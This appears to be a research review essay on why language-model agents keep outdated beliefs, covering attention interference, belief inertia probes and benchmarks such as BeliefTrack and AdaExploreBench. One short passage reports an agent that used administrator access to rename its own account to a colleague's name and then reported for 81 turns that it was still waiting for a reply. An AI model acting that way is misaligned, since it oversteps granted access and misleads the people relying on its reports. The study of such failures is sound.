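Wang and Sun found that larger models resist proactive interference better, but Chattaraj and Raj did not. They found that model size explains 49% of the variation in scores on the first value but only 6% on the latest, which is too little to distinguish from chance.

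The size figures in the later study are partly guesses, since many developers do not publish them. It lists GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano at 2.5 trillion parameters each, though the last two are smaller models. Wang and Sun restricted their analysis to open models. The later study's results for the Llama models, whose sizes Meta publishes, look more like Wang and Sun's. The score on the latest value rises from 1 at 1 billion parameters to 57 at 8 billion and to between 87 and 100 at 70 billion, then falls to 57 at 405 billion.

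Errors in the size estimates cannot fully explain the result, because the same estimates did predict scores on the first value. The choice of models also matters. Chattaraj and Raj included six reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before answering, while Wang and Sun left such models out of their analysis of size. All six score below average on the latest value, and five are listed as very large, which weakens any link between size and score.

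The studies also differ on how often models invent answers. Chattaraj and Raj classified 9,753 errors on the latest value and found that 56.1% were earlier values from the right category, 42.5% gave no value, and 0.2% were invented values. Wang and Sun found that invented values became common at high loads. Neither study explains the difference.

The third disagreement is about which old value models return. With 3 values per category, the wrong answers in Chattaraj and Raj's study came mostly from the very start of the stream. Under light loads, the wrong answers from Wang and Sun's models were mostly values from just before the last one. Qwen2.5-7B also tended to return the most recent old value in Guo and colleagues' experiments. With two old values in the prompt, all 54 of its old-value errors were the more recent one. With eight, 44% were the most recent one, compared with the 12.5%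 expected from a random choice. If the guard has moved several times, the first pattern would lead the agent to avoid the guard's first corridor, and the second would lead it to avoid the corridor just before the current one.

### The usual human pattern

Chattaraj and Raj say their result is the reverse of the usual finding in people, who tend to lose old associations to new ones. But whether people lose them depends on how soon they are tested. In *Test delay and change awareness moderate retroactive and proactive memory effects*, Cox, Kelley and colleagues (2026) had people learn a pair such as "knee–bone" from one list and then "knee–bend" from another. Later, people saw "knee" and tried to recall the word from one of the lists. On an immediate test, the second list impaired recall of the first. After a day, it no longer did, and people trying to recall the second list produced more words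 from the first.

Most of the earlier studies Cox and colleagues review show the same shift from retroactive to proactive interference over time, but there are exceptions. In *Retrieval Competition in Proactive Interference*, an earlier list lowered recall of a later one by 11 percentage points on an immediate test. After a delay, the difference was 2 points, which could be due to chance.

A model answers right after reading, so the immediate test is the closer comparison, and on that test the contrast with people mostly holds. But these people had seen one change per word and had to answer from memory. The models faced up to 299 changes per category and could attend to the whole list as they answered, much as a person with the list in front of them could look up the last entry.

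### How attention could select an old value

Most language models are transformers, which use a mechanism called attention to draw on earlier text. Before the model answers, attention scores each earlier piece of text by how well it matches the information needed. It then turns the scores into weights that add up to one, and text with more weight has more influence on the answer.

Suppose the line with the guard's current location gets 20 times as much weight as each outdated line. If there are k outdated lines, the current line gets 20 / (20 + k) of the total weight on all these lines.

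| Outdated lines | Share of the current line |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 |
| 10 | 0.67 |
| 100 | 0.17 |
| 299 | 0.06 |

The current line matches the question just as well in the last row as in the first, but it has more competitors. Plotted against the logarithm of k, the share follows a falling S-curve that is nearly straight in the middle, much like the decline that Wang and Sun measured. (Other mechanisms could produce a similar curve, so the resemblance is weak evidence.)

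Guo and colleagues analyze a version of this competition in a transformer with a single layer, where the chance of giving each answer equals its share of attention. They also show that being nearer to the question does not guarantee a higher score. Many models represent distance by rotating the numbers that stand for a piece of text, and a rotation eventually repeats. In their simplest example, the rotation repeats every ten positions. A current value one position back gets about six times as much attention as an old value five positions back. Moving both five positions further back reverses the ratio, though their order hasn't changed. Real models combine many rotations of different speeds and can learn to track order, but this way of representing distance does not ensure that they do.

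Chattaraj and Raj propose that models are biased towards early text in particular. In a transformer that reads from left to right, every later word can attend to the first words, but few words can attend to the last ones, so early text may gain extra influence. They inferred this from the models' answers and acknowledge that they did not test it by examining attention.

*Lost in the Middle* (2025) gives some evidence that reading direction matters. A recurrent network trained to recall lists from left to right favoured the first items, while T5, a transformer whose encoder reads in both directions, did not. But the lists contained no outdated items, so the experiment does not show that the same bias makes models prefer an outdated value.

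Guo and colleagues provide the most direct evidence, because they examined the internal activity of open models as well as their answers. They trained a simple classifier to read the current value from that activity just before the model answered. Even when the model then gave an old value, the classifier assigned the current value an average probability of 85% in Qwen2.5-7B and 82% in Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 3% to 6% when the labels were shuffled. The models had therefore not lost the current value, though this does not prove that they use it.

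In Qwen2.5-7B, the share of attention on old values was 19.4 percentage points higher when the model gave an old value than when it answered correctly. In Llama 3.1 8B, the difference was only 1.2 points and could be due to chance.

The researchers also changed the models' attention to test whether it affects their answers. In Pythia-160M, a model small enough to test piece by piece, they removed the attention heads (units that each compute their own weights) that most favoured old values. This corrected 38.4% of old-value errors, compared with 8.7% when they removed random heads from the same layers. In Llama 3.1 8B, shifting attention from the old values to the current one corrected 395 of 467 such errors. A cruder, fixed shift corrected only 13 of 491 in Qwen2.5-14B. A separate program had already identified the current value in these trials, so they show that attention can control the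 answer, but not that a model could make the correction by itself.

This is good evidence for the explanation in a few small models, but nobody has made the same measurements in the leading closed models. According to *Learning to Forget* (2026), every stored entry takes part in every attention computation, and transformers have no mechanism for selectively inhibiting outdated ones. If so, removing old entries from memory should help. But a model can learn to give outdated entries such low attention scores that they have almost no influence.

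### One moved object

Claude Opus 4.5 scored only 8 points lower on the latest value than on the first, and the six smallest gaps among the 39 models all belong to Claude models. Even if the individual scores are rough, this pattern across one developer's models suggests that training or design can remove most of the asymmetry.

Newer models also do much better when asked only one question. Guo and colleagues listed 256 old values of a record before its current one and asked only for the current value. GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were right in all 36 cases and DeepSeek V4 Pro in 34, while the older GPT-4o gave an old value in 32. GPT-5 did much worse in the 39-model study, which may be partly because each session had 46 categories. Wang and Sun found that accuracy falls steeply as a model has to report values for more categories. The single-question test is closer to the situation of an agent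 walking down a corridor, which usually needs the location of only one guard.

A model whose environment changes mid-task rarely has hundreds of old locations to choose from. With only 3 values per category, models in the 39-model study answered correctly about 94% of the time. In the text version of the simulated homes, the models that found nearly every change had only one old state per object to contend with. Interference can explain these high scores, because one old value interferes little with the new one, but for the same reason it cannot easily explain the many failures that occur after a single change.

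Even one outdated value can severely impair some models' performance. On the frozen lake, GPT-4o had only one note for each square, yet outdated notes led it into many more holes, even though it could identify those notes as outdated when asked. Testing whether a model can identify the current value does not measure whether it applies that judgment while planning a route.

When a change happens only once, models can err in the opposite direction. *Dynamic Theory of Mind as a Temporal Memory Problem* (Nguyen, Phan and Gonzalez, 2026) presents DToM-Track, a benchmark built from short conversations in which a person changes their mind. In one example, Alex expects to book a restaurant table for the same day, then learns that the restaurant needs 24 hours' notice. The model answers multiple-choice questions about what Alex believed before the change and what Alex believes now.

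Six models averaged 63.9% accuracy on questions about the current belief and 27.7% on questions about the earlier one, where guessing would give 25%. Every model did worse on the earlier belief. Llama 3.1 8B got only 12.1% of those questions right, well below guessing, so it was favoring a wrong option. That option was most likely the new belief, which is among the choices in the published example.

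Three of the six models, all from the Llama family, were also tested in the 39-model study, where they did better on the first value than on the latest. The same models show retroactive interference in the conversations and proactive interference in the 39-model study, which is hard to explain by a fixed bias towards early text. Among other differences between the tasks, the conversations signal the change with a cue such as "Actually", and the question about the earlier belief requires the model to work out when the change occurred. The six models are also small or old by the standards of 2026. Still, a short conversation with one change is closer to an ordinary agent's task than a stream of 300 values is, and the models favoured the new belief in these conversations.

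Keeping the old information can also be better than letting a model condense it. *Supersede* (Patel, 2026) tested GPT-5.4 on conversations in which facts about a user change. The model answered 92% of questions correctly with the whole history in its context, including the old facts, and 77% when it had to rely on a limited memory that it maintained itself. If old facts in the context were the main obstacle, the model should have done worse with the full history.

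Interference probably doesn't explain some of the newest models' failures, even though they resemble it. Guo and colleagues gave models a log of 2,048 operations that moved 16 items around 16 slots, then asked what was in one slot. GPT-5.6 Sol was right in 9 of 40 cases and Claude Opus 4.8 in 18, though both were right every time when they could read the final contents directly. All 13 of Opus's wrong answers named an item that had been in that slot earlier. But after so many moves, most items have been in most slots, so almost any wrong answer would name one. In one failure, Opus correctly traced the slot's contents back through 210 moves and then misread a single operation, so it went wrong while working out the current state, before it could choose between an old answer and a new one.

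The interference explanation is weakest for silent changes. In every test with overwritten values, the text states the new value as plainly as the old ones. But when a guard moves unannounced from the north corridor to the east one, an agent that finds the north corridor empty has only the old line placing the guard there. No line gives the new location, so the agent has no correct location to select.

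## Second explanation: models see the new evidence and keep the old belief

The second explanation is that the model reads the new evidence but revises its earlier belief too little or not at all. For example, an agent reads a report that the north corridor is empty, then plans its next step as if the guard were still there. The report gives it reason to drop that belief, even if nothing tells it where the guard went. Unlike interference, this failure requires only one belief and one observation against it.

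### A hundred ignored observations

In *Seeing Isn't Believing*, Wang, Leong and colleagues (2026) looked for this failure in ALFWorld, a text-only simulated household. In one example, an agent that needs a knife goes to a table and reads that there is one on it. It then writes that it still has to find a knife and goes to search elsewhere. Most of the unsuccessful runs they examined contained similar lapses.

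They collected 100 such cases from agents trained for the task, some by copying expert runs and others by trial and error with rewards. For each case, they turned the ignored fact into a yes/no question, such as whether there is a knife on the table. They then put the question to the model at three points in the run:

1. before the action that produced the observation
2. after the action, but before the model had read the result
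3. after the model had read the result

This belief probe does not wait for a written answer. Before a language model writes a word, it gives every word it could write next a score, called a logit, and higher scores make a word more likely. Wang and colleagues took the score for "yes" minus the score for "no". Some questions invite a "no" whatever the situation, so they also asked each question without the record of the run and subtracted that difference:

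lean = (yes − no, with the record) − (yes − no, without it)

The belief value equals the lean if the true answer is "yes", and the lean with its sign reversed if the true answer is "no". A positive value means that the model leans towards the truth. Suppose the model reads that the knife is on the table, which is true, and is asked whether it is there. It gives "yes" a score of 2 and "no" a score of 3. The difference is −1, which makes "no" about 2.7 times as likely as "yes". If the difference is already −0.4 when the model sees the question alone, subtracting that gives a belief value of −0.6, so the model leans towards the wrong answer.

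Before the action, the values were close to zero, meaning the agents had no firm view. After the action but before its result, the values were clearly negative because the agents expected the wrong outcome. Reading the result raised the values a little, but they stayed negative regardless of how the agents had learned the task. Wang and colleagues call this belief inertia.

To test whether the wrong belief caused the failure, the researchers added a correct description of the household to the record and let the agents continue. The belief values became positive and the agents completed many more tasks, so they could evidently act well on a correct belief.

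### Doubts about the probe

Part of the result follows from how the cases were chosen. Wang and colleagues picked the 100 cases because the agent's next piece of reasoning ignored the observation. In a separate check on 100 samples, the probe agreed with the agent's next piece of reasoning 92% to 96% of the time, so it will nearly always find a wrong belief when that reasoning is wrong. The first two measurements are more informative because they place the start of the error between the action and its result.

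The probe also measures a preference between two first words, which can differ from the model's actual answer. In the example above, suppose the model leans towards "no" by 1.4 when it sees the question alone. The belief value is then +0.4, which counts as a correct belief, though the model would still answer "no". Other work also finds that the result depends on how beliefs are measured. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) compares beliefs read from inside models with the beliefs they state during games. In early rounds, the internal beliefs followed Bayes' rule much more closely than the stated ones.

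The correction changes more than the agent's belief. It puts a plain statement at the very end of the context, and it describes the state of the household, which may include facts the agent had not observed. Either difference could raise the success rate of an agent with no inertia. Repeating the ignored observation word for word would have been a fairer test. Wang and colleagues tried something close to this across their benchmarks by making agents restate the latest observation before acting. This usually helped, but less than their own method did.

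These cases also differ from a change in the environment because the stale belief was never true. The knife was on the table all along, and the agent believed the table was empty because it had wrongly predicted the result of its own action a moment earlier. When a guard walks away unannounced, by contrast, a belief that was true and well supported becomes false. In the text version of the simulated homes, the models nearly always gave up beliefs of this second kind when they had to.

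One result clearly supports a separate explanation. Wang and colleagues cut the record down to the latest two turns, which left the ignored observation visible with little other text around it. The agents still ignored it in 95% of the cases. A buildup of outdated values cannot explain this, because almost all the old text was gone, although the two remaining turns may have included the agent's own mistaken plan.

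### Writing down what changed

Wang and colleagues' remedy, called estimate-verify-update, makes the agent write three things before it acts: what it expected its last action to do, whether the result matched, and a short summary of what it now believes. The summary replaces most of the earlier record. Despite the name, the agent writes down what it expected after it has already read the result.

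The table gives success rates on tasks unlike those in training, before and after adding the method. VirtualHome is another household simulation, and ScienceWorld consists of elementary science experiments. ReAct is a common way of running agents in which the model writes a thought before every action.

| Model | How it works or learned | ALFWorld | VirtualHome | ScienceWorld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
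| DeepSeek V3.2 | Writes a thought before each action (ReAct) | 47.6% → 49.8% | 12.8% → 13.6% | 57.8% → 60.9% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | Acts without writing thoughts | 42.3% → 47.6% | 7.2% → 12.8% | 46.0% → 52.2% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Trained on expert runs | 50.7% → 56.7% | 20.0% → 34.4% | 13.7% → 45.3% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Trained by trial and error | 70.8% → 79.1% | 24.8% → 36.0% | 52.8% → 70.8% |

The gains are large for the small trained model and slight for DeepSeek V3.2 with ReAct. Each test has 125 to 161 tasks, so DeepSeek's three gains in the first row amount to three, one and five extra tasks, which could be due to chance. DeepSeek gained more over a baseline in which it acted without writing out its thoughts. This suggests that the method has little inertia left to remove in a capable model that already reasons before each step.

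Even the large gains have more than one possible source. The small models used a new format and were also trained on it, so they practised both stating the situation and choosing actions. The shorter record could also help by itself. Wang and colleagues compared their method with MEM1, which condenses the record without asking the model to compare its expectation with the result. On ScienceWorld, their method scored 4 points higher on familiar tasks and 6 points higher on unfamiliar ones, so condensing the record accounts for only part of the benefit. Extra writing does not explain the gain. When they told DeepSeek to reflect several times before acting, it wrote more but succeeded less often than with their method, 46.3% against 49.8%.

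### Scientific agents that notice and carry on

An agent in a household gets its answer after one look, but in laboratory work evidence builds up over many steps, and an early hypothesis has more time to take hold. Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026), in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, tested three models on tasks in eight scientific fields, most of them in chemistry and materials science. In one task, the agent must identify the metal ions in an unknown solution by adding reagents, watching for precipitates and testing the colour of a flame.

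A language model then labelled the steps in a sample of runs as hypotheses, tests, evidence, judgements and so on, and drew links between them. According to Science News' *AI bots ignore evidence. Can we trust them with science?*, the sample contained 619 runs. In 68% of the runs, the agent collected at least one piece of evidence that it never used. In 71%, it never updated a belief. Contrary evidence led it to a new hypothesis in only 26%. N. M. Anoop Krishnan, who worked on the study, told Science News that even with clear evidence against a line of investigation, the AI "refuses to change the hypothesis or the plan."

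The results for individual models make that summary look too simple.

| Share of runs in which the agent... | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-4o | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|
| left some evidence unused | 81% | 77% | 35% |
| left a contradiction unresolved | 23% | 24% | 8% |
| changed its hypothesis after contrary evidence | 41% | 21% | 13% |
| never revised a hypothesis | 57% | 78% | 82% |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 left evidence unused most often, but it also revised its beliefs most often. If unused evidence were a sign of rigidity, Claude should have revised less often than other models. More likely, it had more runs with unused evidence because it made more tool calls and gathered more evidence, and a run counts if even one item goes unused. Unused evidence was also most common in tasks such as setting up a simulation, where the agent follows a known procedure and may have no hypothesis to revise.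 And an agent doesn't need to revise its hypothesis if the first one was right.

The row on contradictions comes closest to the second explanation, and its rates are much lower than the headline figures. Even these rates depend on how a model labelled the runs. Experts agreed with about 96% of the model's labels and links in a sample of 25 runs. But evidence counts as unused when a link is missing, and checking existing links does little to reveal missing ones. The labelling model also read each run in short, overlapping stretches, so it could easily miss that the agent used a piece of evidence much later.

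Science News also describes a YouTuber who held a pen at both ends and asked chatbots what would happen when he let go of one end. They said that it would swing down. He then let go of one end on live video and kept the pen level with his other hand, but ChatGPT answered, "I saw the pen rotate exactly as expected." The article says that this was not a vision problem, because the chatbots could name the pen's colour and brand. But those are visible in a single frame, whereas judging movement requires comparing frames. Poor perception could therefore be mistaken for a stubborn belief here, as with the turned objects in the simulated homes.

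Zhang and Li (2026), in *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, found clearer cases of agents that notice contrary evidence and keep their answer. They edited the data files behind 18 questions about gene activity in individual cells. One version of each file lacked the evidence for the usual answer, and another contained evidence for a different answer. They deleted a gene called PECAM1 from one dataset and asked which gene identifies the cells that line blood vessels. The agent wrote that PECAM1 was not in the dataset and then answered PECAM1, as "the only option left."

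Across the 18 questions, Claude agents gave the usual answer 95% of the time with the original data and 83% of the time with no data, so they were often answering from what they had learned in training. Their accuracy was 41% when a correct answer counted only if the agents also responded properly to both kinds of edit.

Zhang and Li then weakened the old belief without changing the evidence. On ten questions, they replaced the gene names with meaningless labels so that the agents could no longer recall what each gene does. The share of runs that followed the reversed evidence rose from 58% to 93%. The agents could therefore read the reversed data correctly, but their existing beliefs about the genes had made them less likely to follow it.

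This is a better test of the second explanation than a probe, because it changes the strength of the belief and measures the effect on the answer. But the belief came from training, not from an earlier step of the task, and keeping it was not always a mistake. If a well-studied marker gene appears in the wrong cells, a mislabelled dataset is a more plausible cause than a discovery. A careful biologist might also give the textbook answer, ideally with a warning.

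### Three months of news

*FutureSim* (Goel, Chandak and colleagues, 2026) tested agents in a changing world, unlike the laboratory tasks, where the truth stays the same while the agent investigates it. It replayed the news from January to March 2026, one day at a time, to agents whose training had ended earlier. The agents had 330 questions about coming events, such as who would win an election. They could search the articles published so far, give probabilities for up to five answers to each question, and revise their forecasts on any day before the outcome was known.

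The score for each question is

score = 1 − Σ (probability given − actual outcome)²

where the sum runs over all the answers the agent proposed and the correct one, and the actual outcome is 1 for the correct answer and 0 for the others. A certain and correct forecast scores 1, and a certain and wrong one scores −1. If an agent gives no probability to anything, it scores 0. An agent that gives probability p to a single wrong answer scores −p², so it would do better to withdraw the forecast.

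Goel and colleagues gave several agents the same poor set of starting forecasts, taken from the weakest model in the study. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro improved on them by similar amounts over the three months, but none reached an average score of 0. An agent could have scored 0 by withdrawing every forecast on the first day, and the stronger agents had finished above 0 when they started with their own forecasts. The agents also received feedback, as each question was settled, showing that they were scoring below 0. Some of the shortfall may come from questions that were settled before the agents had time to react, but GPT-5.5 and Claude had three months to revise forecasts they would not have made themselves.

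A second comparison tested GPT-5.5 with its own forecasts.

| What GPT-5.5 could do | Questions right |
|---|---|
| Forecast without any new articles | 17.9% |
| Update its forecasts day by day as articles arrived | 24.8% |
| Answer each question fresh, one day before the outcome | 31.2% |

The daily agent achieved about half of the improvement available from the new articles. In the last row, the model had no earlier forecast to keep, which fits the second explanation well. But it could also focus on each question, whereas the daily agent had to keep up with hundreds. If the daily agent never returned to a question, it kept its old forecast because it didn't see the new evidence, and the second explanation would not apply. Before the researchers changed the instructions, DeepSeek and Qwen agents in early trials made their forecasts on the first day and then did nothing except move to the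 next day.

Goel and colleagues also noticed agents treating explanations and lessons from their own notes as established facts, which led to overconfident mistakes. This could plausibly make an old belief stronger than the evidence justifies. But the notes also helped keep agents from changing their beliefs too much. When a search returned weak or old articles, agents that could not keep notes tended to reason from scratch and move too far towards a plausible answer that the evidence did not support.

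### Revising too much as well as too little

That opposite error is the basis of a rival explanation, which is that models may simply be bad at judging when to revise, with no particular attachment to old beliefs. They would then keep some outdated beliefs and also drop some that still hold, but a test that contains only real changes would detect only the first error. In *DeltaLogic*, Dhanda (2026) credits an earlier benchmark, Belief-R (Wilie et al., 2024), with raising this tension between updating and stability. Several tests since Belief-R measure both.

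*When Should Models Change Their Minds?* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) introduces BeliefTrack, a benchmark that tests whether a model updates its beliefs when the evidence changes, keeps them when the evidence adds nothing new, and ignores remarks that are not evidence. In one task, the model works out a hidden rule about groups of three numbers. In the other, it finds the fault in an electrical circuit. After each turn, the model lists every possibility that still fits the evidence, and a program checks the list.

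Suppose the hidden rule is either "ascending order" or "sum greater than 10". The model learns that the numbers 3, 8, 1 obey the rule. They are not in ascending order but add up to 12, so only the second possibility remains. The model later receives a correction that 3, 8, 1 break the rule. It now has to drop the second possibility and return to the first, which it had ruled out.

The table shows the percentage of examples that two open-weight models failed.

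| Demand | Qwen2.5-7B, rules | Qwen2.5-7B, circuits | Qwen3.5-9B, rules | Qwen3.5-9B, circuits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Update after a correction | 98.0% | 98.0% | 60.0% | 62.7% |
| Keep when nothing new arrives | 99.0% | 99.0% | 47.0% | 43.2% |
| Ignore irrelevant remarks | 97.0% | 97.0% | 83.7% | 95.4% |

The scoring is strict because the list must match exactly and a model fails an example if it gets any one of several runs wrong. With three independent runs, a 20% chance of error in each would produce a 49% failure rate. Comparing the rows is still useful. A model that merely clung to its beliefs would do well at keeping them and at ignoring irrelevant remarks, but Qwen3.5-9B does neither reliably. It does worst when irrelevant remarks suggest a wrong answer, especially if they appear to come from an authority.

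The longer the models waited for a correction, the more often they failed to make it. But they also drifted away from a correct list more often as redundant evidence for it accumulated, which is the opposite of what inertia predicts.

BeliefTrack also counts any wrong list after the correction as a failure to update, whether or not it resembles the old one, so a failure is not necessarily inertia. When Xu and colleagues asked models to rank the possibilities, a rule that the correction had restored often stayed near the bottom, which does look like an old belief surviving. In other cases, a model ranked the right possibility first and then left it out of its list, so the error was not in its beliefs.

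Training also improved the models on all three demands at once. After training on only the updating and keeping parts of the rule task, Qwen3.5-9B failed 8% of the tests of updating, 6% of the tests of keeping and 19% of the tests with irrelevant remarks. If the main fault had been a reluctance to change, making the model readier to change should have made it worse at the other two. It seems to have learned to tell which messages matter. But every update in BeliefTrack comes with an explicit notice of correction, so the failures and the improvement may not carry over to unannounced changes.

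*AGM-Bench* tested seven models against Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson's theory of belief revision, using 2,400 invented scenarios. The models usually accepted new information, as the theory requires, but they also gave up unrelated beliefs that it requires them to keep. Over successive revisions, they kept information that had been withdrawn, and they dropped beliefs that the new evidence did not affect. The reasoning models o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 handled a single revision better than ordinary chat models, but their performance declined faster as revisions accumulated.

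The best evidence for rigidity comes from small models. Dhanda had four small models judge whether a conclusion followed from a few premises, then changed one premise and asked again. Inertia here is the share of answers that stayed the same when they should have changed, and over-flipping is the share that changed when they should have stayed the same. Both measures count only cases where the model's first answer was right.

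| Model | Right before the change | Right after it | Inertia | Over-flipping | "Uncertain" after the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 30% | 40% | 40% | 0% | 100% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 67% | 47% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 65% | 45% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Phi-4-mini | 95% | 85% | 20% | 10% | 35% |

The two larger Qwen models kept most of the answers they should have changed and made no unnecessary changes, as rigid models would. Qwen3-1.7B was always right when a new premise supported the conclusion, and always wrong when a premise was removed or a new one defeated the conclusion.

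The last column suggests another cause for part of this pattern. When a supporting premise disappears, the correct answer becomes "uncertain", but the two larger Qwen models never gave that answer after a change. They would have got these cases wrong even if they had revised their answers. Qwen3-0.6B answered "uncertain" every time, so it got these cases right without revising anything. Each model was also tested on only 20 or 30 examples, so each rate is based on a handful of cases.

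### How large a revision should be

A model can revise its belief in the right direction but by the wrong amount. In *BayesBench*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) showed models the results of coin flips one at a time and asked them to predict the next. For a predictor with no prior reason to favour heads or tails, the ideal probability of heads after n heads in t flips is (1 + n) / (2 + t), which gives 0.745 after 75 heads in 100 flips. Small models' predictions stayed too close to one half, while those of larger models often moved too far towards 0 or 1.

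This looks like rigidity in small models and overreaction in large ones, but the question makes the result hard to interpret. If a coin lands heads three times in four, the best prediction for each flip is heads. A model that puts nearly all its probability on the word "heads" may therefore be predicting the next flip rather than estimating the coin's bias. Like the yes/no probe for the knife, the test treats a preference between words as a belief.

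In another of their tasks, models read a person's film ratings, worked out which of four types of viewer the person was, and predicted a further rating. Samanta and colleagues measured how far each answer was from the ideal one on a scale from 0 to 100, where 0 is a perfect match. Some distance was unavoidable because the ideal reasoner had somewhat more information about each type than the models did. The 70-billion-parameter version of Llama was closer to the ideal than the 3-billion one on the type of viewer (45 versus 61), but further from it on the rating (53 versus 28), even though the rating follows from the type. Someone who saw only the predictions might think the larger model had failed to learn from the ratings.

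The coins and the viewers never change in these tasks, and the models date from 2024. Newer models can come much closer to the ideal. In *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026), models choose experiments to discover a hidden fact, and errors in their updates cut their success by at least 30% compared with an ideal reasoner. *From Prompts to Posteriors* also reports that the gap shrank considerably for every model when it could reason before answering, and that Gemma-4-31B-it then matched the ideal reasoner's success.

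Models can also change their beliefs when nothing calls for it. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, asked models 51 survey questions on topics such as gun control, had them read long texts by political and historical figures, and asked again. Nobody tried to persuade the models or told them to reconsider. The share of answers that changed sides ranged from 7% for GPT-OSS-120B to 27% for Grok 4. When the models did their own research and kept shorter notes, 2% to 11% of answers changed.

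Blanking out the sentences most relevant to a question did not consistently reduce these shifts, so specific arguments in the texts were probably not the main cause. A few answers might have changed anyway if the models were asked again. Also, an observation can settle a belief about a guard but not an opinion about gun control. Still, models whose opinions shift this easily while reading do not hold all their beliefs rigidly.

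### Telling rigidity from poor judgement

A common measure of belief revision cannot show whether models update too little. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) correlates the size of each change in a model's beliefs with the change that Bayes' theorem requires, and finds a closer match in larger and more capable models. But a correlation ignores scale, so a model that always changed its beliefs by a tenth of the required amount would still get a perfect score. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* uses the same kind of measure and finds that the match gets worse as a game goes on, which could come from updates that are too small, too large or in the wrong direction.

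A more informative test would measure both how often a model revises when it should and how often it revises when it should not. A rigid model would score low on both, while one with poor judgement would score low on the first and high on the second. By this standard, the larger Qwen models in DeltaLogic look rigid, at 40% and 0%. Phi-4-mini, at 80% and 10%, makes both kinds of error but is much better at distinguishing when to revise.

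Researchers could adapt the treasure example to test silent changes. They would tell the model how often the treasure moves and how often a look misses it, so the model wouldn't have to guess either number. They would then show it the treasure, let some steps pass, and have it look once and find nothing. With the earlier settings, the model should go elsewhere if the sighting is at least fifteen steps old. A rigid model would keep going back even when the sighting was much older than that. A model with poor judgement would sometimes leave after one step and sometimes return after fifty, because the sighting's age would have little effect on its choice.

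Like the test with the simulated homes, this one would also need a fresh copy of the model. The copy would get a short summary of the same facts, but it would not have seen the treasure or acted on the sighting itself. If the copy also keeps going back, the failure comes from how the model weighs the evidence, not from having already held the belief.

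## Third explanation: models do not look for the change or find its cause

The third explanation is that models fail before they have the decisive evidence, either because they never look for it or because they notice something odd and misread its cause. For example, an agent that finds the guard gone from the north corridor still has to find out where the guard went and why. On this account, models revise their beliefs well enough once they have that evidence.

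*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where some code was stored. The agent was logged in to the company chat as an administrator. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to a different colleague, and for the remaining 81 turns reported that it was still waiting for a reply. Two of its observations contained evidence of the mistake, but it never stopped to check.

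### A rule that changes midway

*AdaExploreBench* (Wang, Lai and colleagues, 2026) is a test in which the agent decides how much to investigate. Its 256 episodes involve decisions in finance, healthcare, cybersecurity and manufacturing. In one, the agent is a supervisor scheduling a factory's work orders. Each order comes with eight numbers, such as the labour hours remaining and the trend in the line's output. The agent picks one of four responses, from leaving the schedule alone to moving the order elsewhere.

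A hidden rule determines the reward for each response. Only three of the eight numbers matter, and the agent has to discover which ones and whether a high value calls for a stronger or weaker response. It knows the four general forms a rule can take, such as adding the numbers up or checking them in order of priority.

An episode has 12 batches of eight orders. Before each batch, the agent can invent up to 16 test cases and see what all four responses would pay in each, or it can skip this step. After the fifth, sixth or seventh batch, the rule changes without notice. A new factor replaces one of the old ones, and the effect of another old factor reverses. The researchers chose the later orders so that the change alters the best response in half of them.

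After the agent finishes a batch, they also remove the orders and its choices from the context but keep the payoffs and the agent's own test cases. The agent can therefore tell from falling payoffs that something has changed, but it has to run new tests to learn what.

The main score, calibrated accuracy, gives partial credit for choices that are nearly as good as the best one. Each choice first receives

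(its payoff − the worst payoff) / (the best payoff − the worst payoff)

and the researchers rescale the average so that random choices score 0% and perfect ones 100%. In one factory case the four responses pay 0.14, 0.50, −0.31 and −0.33. The first response receives 0.57 before rescaling, and a random choice would receive 0.40 on average.

The researchers also ask the agent which factors matter, and in which direction, just before the change and again at the end, and they keep the answers out of its context. The differences between the two answers are the changes the agent has registered. Change recognition is the F1 score of these changes against the true changes, which always include one factor that is removed, one that is added and one whose direction is reversed.

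| Model | Calibrated accuracy | Change recognition | Same report before and after | Test cases per episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 67.3% | 63.7% | 12.1% | 88 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 61.9% | 47.6% | 21.9% | 99 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 52.9% | 44.5% | 29.4% | 113 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 37.7% | 25.9% | 54.2% | 42 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 35.1% | 10.0% | 65.6% | 23 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 20.6% | 10.3% | 44.3% | 13 |
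| Qwen3.5-9B | 12.3% | 13.8% | 29.6% | 8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.1% | 6.3% | 33.3% | 5 |

In 36.3% of the episodes with both reports complete, the agent described the same rule before and after the change. Six models had been doing clearly better than chance before the change, and their accuracy fell by an average of 26.9 points in the first batch under the new rule. In the last two batches, it was still 7 to 19 points below its earlier level.

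Change recognition measures initial learning as well as revision, because an agent that never knew a factor mattered cannot notice that it has stopped mattering. Just before the change, Gemini 3.8 Flash named exactly the right three factors in 44% of its reports, GPT-6 Sol in 38% and GPT-6 Luna in 21%.

Comparing how much agents test when the rule changes and when it stays fixed indicates more directly whether they look for the change. GPT-6 Sol ran 57 test cases per episode when the rule stayed fixed and 99 when it changed, so it evidently reacted to something. GPT-6 Luna ran 21 and 23, respectively. It barely increased its testing even though its payoffs had fallen, as the third explanation predicts.

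### More evidence, better choices, the same blind spot

The researchers ran seven of the models on three more versions of the test. One leaves the finished orders and choices in the context, another never changes the rule, and the third requires a minimum number of test cases before every batch. The table gives calibrated accuracy.

| Model | Standard test | Past orders left visible | Rule never changes | Testing required |
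|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 61.9% | 66.6% | 62.5% | 54.0% |
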